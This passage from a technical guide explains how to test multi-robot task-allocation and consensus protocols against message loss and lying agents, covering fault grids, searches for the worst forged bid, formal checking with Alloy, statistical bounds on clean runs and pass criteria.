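- Result: within 30 seconds, the honest agents agree on who has each task, and no two of them do the same one.

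Sao and colleagues list the conditions under which their event-driven CBBA converges. One is a fixed network, so a designer whose robots move can see that the guarantee does not apply.

### Choosing the measures

Tests of agreement protocols usually check three properties, which Winter, Buse and colleagues (2023) call termination, agreement and validity in *Randomized Testing of Byzantine Fault Tolerant Algorithms*. Termination means that every honest agent eventually decides, agreement means that no two honest agents decide differently, and validity means that they decide only on something an honest agent proposed. A test can't wait indefinitely, so Winter and colleagues counted a run of PBFT as a failure if most agents had not processed a request within 20 seconds.

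An allocator needs more specific measures:

- The number of tasks completed, duplicated and uncovered, counted separately because their costs differ.
- Whether the allocation settles, and how long it takes.
- The time from an attacker's removal until the total score recovers. After an attacker has outbid everyone and left, IACA recovers but CBAA never does. "Never" is a result, so the designer should record it.
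- The number of honest agents that the team wrongly excludes.

The designer also has to decide in advance how to count runs that don't finish. In Lott and Honary's planning test, 1,447 of 4,500 attempts reached the 500-round limit. They reported reliability over all attempts, but with ten targets and perfect delivery they compared routes only on the 68 of 100 layouts that all five methods settled. If they had averaged each method's routes over its own successes, a method could have looked better by failing on the hard layouts.

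### Crossing loss with lying

The designer should test every method on the same scenarios, as in Lott and Honary's benchmark. The tests should also combine message loss with lying agents, because a safeguard against one can do harm when the other is present.

Suppose the team accuses any winner whose completion report does not arrive, and each agent sends its report three times. With perfect links, this rule catches D when it skips a task and accuses nobody else. If the links independently drop a quarter of messages, there is about a 17 per cent chance that at least one of the twelve links loses all three copies, so that one honest agent accuses another. If they drop half, the chance is about 80 per cent. A test with liars alone would miss this problem, because it appears only when messages are lost and agents can make accusations.

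A test grid for the claim above could have five loss conditions (no loss, a tenth of messages lost independently, a quarter lost independently, a quarter lost in bursts, and one agent cut off for ten seconds), each run with no lying agent and with one. The designer should add a few runs that go beyond what the claim covers, such as two lying agents or half the messages lost, to see how the system fails.

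Winter and colleagues ran a grid of this kind on a simple PBFT program that they expected to contain bugs. In each run of four agents, a network split dropped messages in some randomly chosen rounds, and one agent sent altered messages in others. The table shows how many of 200 runs broke at least one property.

| Rounds with altered messages | No network faults | One round with a split | Two rounds with splits |
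|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not run | 34 | 53 |
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 61 |
| 2 | 7 | 40 | 59 |

Splits alone only stopped the program from finishing, while altered messages also made agents disagree or accept an invalid request. Splits don't appear to make altered messages much more harmful, since the count for both together, 36, is close to 34 plus 4. But the combination exposed a bug in how the program changed leaders. A split forced the change, and the lying agent then altered the new leader's message. Published comparisons of task allocators seem to vary either message loss or lying, but not both.

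The grid also needs intermediate levels. Oglio and Nesterenko (2026), in *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator*, simulated simplified versions of Bitcoin and Ethereum in which two of twelve members hid the blocks they added and released them later to displace honest ones. In both systems, weak attackers supplied 5 to 6 per cent of the final blocks and strong ones more than 58 per cent. The systems differed only under attackers of medium strength, who supplied 8 to 13 per cent of the final blocks in Bitcoin and 29 to 31 per cent in Ethereum.

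### Why random faults are not enough

Random faults imitate a noisy radio well but not an adversary, who looks for the most harmful message to send. Oglio and Nesterenko note that random misbehaviour is fairly easy to counteract, and that Byzantine agents do the most damage in a coordinated attack that looks realistic to the other agents.

When Winter and colleagues dropped and corrupted messages at random, 41 runs failed to finish because agents crashed while trying to read garbled messages, but no agents disagreed and none accepted an invalid request. Their tool, ByzzFuzz, instead sends well-formed messages with one wrong entry, such as a sequence number that is one too high. This exposed errors in the program's logic that random corruption had missed.

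ByzzFuzz also has the agents' signing keys. If it didn't, receivers would discard every altered message, and the test would check only the signature code. Likewise, someone testing an allocator must be able to sign as D to find out what a lying D can do.

*Twins* (Bano, Sonnino and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to simulate a lying agent without much of the work of programming a convincing one. The tester runs two copies of one agent with the same identity and keys, and varies which other agents each copy can reach. Each copy follows the protocol, but together they send conflicting messages. The tests found no errors in the system they were built for, but within minutes they exposed bugs that the researchers had planted. To test replicated planning this way, a designer could give one copy of D a score of 20 for task 2 and connect it to A, and give the other a score of 3 and connect it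 to B and C.

*Agora* (2026) uses language-model agents to look for bugs in agreement protocols. Besides equivocation, it lists attacks that alter messages, send them to only some agents, deliberately withhold them, forge certificates or exploit time limits.

### Searching for the worst bid

For a small team, a program can test every possible false message. Suppose the agents in the running example use CBAA without signatures and discard any bid above 10. Before bidding starts, an outsider forges one whole-number bid from 1 to 10, and all four agents hear it. The outsider can choose from four names, four tasks and ten values, which makes 160 forgeries to test.

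The last column of the table covers a different attack. The agents sign their bids, and D itself bids 10 for one task and then does nothing.

| Task in the bid | Harmful forgeries, out of 40 | Total after a harmful forgery | Total if D bids 10 and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 20 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 23 | 23 |

The worst forgery is a bid of 10 for task 1 in A's name. A's score is not higher than the recorded bid, so A takes task 2 instead, while the others believe A has task 1. The same bid in any other agent's name does no harm, because A wins the tie.

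Random testing could easily miss the worst forgery. Of the 160 forgeries, 102 do no harm, and the average total is 25.9. A tester who tried 100 forgeries at random would miss the worst one about 53 per cent of the time, but an attacker who knew the scores would use it every time.

After each repair, the designer should run the search again. If agents reject any bid in their own name that they didn't make, the worst total rises to 21, which happens when the outsider bids 8 for task 2 in D's name. Signatures stop all 160 forgeries but don't stop D from lying in its own bids. D's most harmful lie is a bid for task 3, although task 1 has the highest scores. Losing task 3 leaves B with only task 4, where its score is 1.

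A fuller search would also vary when the bid arrives and which agents receive it. Four agents allow 15 possible sets of recipients, which makes 2,400 cases for each arrival time. Larger teams and longer attacks soon produce too many cases to test them all, so the search has to concentrate on likely targets, such as tasks that only one agent does well.

### Checking every case in a small model

Formal checking applies the same idea to the algorithm's rules. The designer describes the agents, their messages and their rules in a precise language, and a program looks for a sequence of events that breaks the claim. Mirzaei and Esposito did this for max-consensus auctions with Alloy, a tool that turns the model and the claim into one logical formula and searches every case up to a chosen size.

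The agents are computing providers that bid to host parts of a customer's network under the rules of a bundle auction. At each step, one agent processes one waiting message. The claim is that all agents list the same winners and bids after a number of messages equal to the number of items times the diameter of the agents' network.

Mirzaei and Esposito varied the agents' policies and found two that affected whether the agents reached agreement. One was whether an item's score could rise as the bundle grew. The other was whether an agent that lost an item kept the later items in its bundle or released them. The agents always reached agreement except when scores could rise and agents released later items. In that case, two honest agents could repeat the same bids forever, as in the earlier example of two tasks that lie close together.

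They then removed the rule that an agent may not bid again for an item it has lost, and Alloy found cases in which the agents never agreed. A malicious agent could keep the auction from finishing by bidding again in this way, which is called a rebidding attack. This result comes from agents that break one of the protocol's rules, although the paper's summary describes the auction as vulnerable even when all agents follow the protocol.

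Mirzaei and Esposito suggest that agents sign their bids and that neighbours keep a history of them, so that they can ignore bids that break the rule against bidding again after being outbid. This defence needs testing under message loss. In CBBA, if C outbids A and later releases the task, A may honestly bid again. A neighbour that missed C's release would wrongly conclude that A had broken the rule.

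Tools can check only small models. Mirzaei and Esposito give only one size, three agents and two items. That check took about a day, and under two hours after they simplified the model. The model as printed also has no step that loses a message. A check that finds no errors therefore covers only the model's rules at that size, and does not rule out errors in the program that runs on the robots.

Later formal checks of bid consensus are hard to find, and Sao and colleagues proved their result by hand. For robot swarms in general, *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that models close to the real control program could previously be checked only for fewer than four robots. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) therefore combines a formal model of the whole swarm with simulations at two levels of detail and tests on real robots.

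### What a clean result proves

In Lott and Honary's planning test, HIPC and DMCHBA each produced a stable plan in 100 of 100 runs, but they may still fail sometimes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 runs without a failure is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent. A designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. If one of the 100 runs had failed, the limit would be 4.7 per cent.

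Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an allocator's failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. A grid of ten test conditions needs more runs per cell, because each cell has its own chance of a misleading clean result. To be 95 per cent confident about all ten cells, the designer can require 99.5 per cent confidence in each, which takes 528 clean runs per cell to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

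The runs must also be independent. In their study of embedded processors, Lott and Honary do not count tasks, calculations or repeated uses of a scenario as separate trials. Ten targets in one mission count as one trial in this calculation.

The limit applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. If the layouts were random and open, the limit doesn't cover a site with a hill that blocks the radio. It also doesn't cover an adversary, who may use only an attack that makes up 1 in 160 random forgeries. *From Bracha to Coded MBRB* (2026), a benchmark of programs for reliable broadcast among agents that may lie, notes that its fault injection is not an exhaustive Byzantine campaign.

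### Pass criteria

The designer should fix the criteria before the first run, so that the results can't influence them. These would suit the claim at the start of this section, with the time limits and lowest acceptable total adjusted to the mission.

| Check | Where to run it | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | All ten cells of the grid, 528 scenarios each | The honest agents list the same owner for every task in every run |
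| Duplicated tasks | Same runs | No two honest agents do the same task |
| Uncovered tasks | Same runs | None without a liar; with one, only tasks that the liar won |
| Settling | Same runs | The plan stops changing within 30 seconds, and unfinished runs count as failures |
| Recovery | Runs in which the tester removes the liar midway | The remaining agents return to the total they reach without it, within a set time |
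| Wrongful exclusion | The five cells without a liar | The team excludes nobody |
| Forged messages | Every single forgery, including replays | No agent's table changes |
| Lies by a member | Every single bid by each member, followed by doing nothing | The worst total is one that the mission can accept |
| Rules of the algorithm | A formal model with the policies the team will use | The tool finds no counterexample |
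| Beyond the claim | Two liars, or half of all messages lost | The team switches to its planned fallback |
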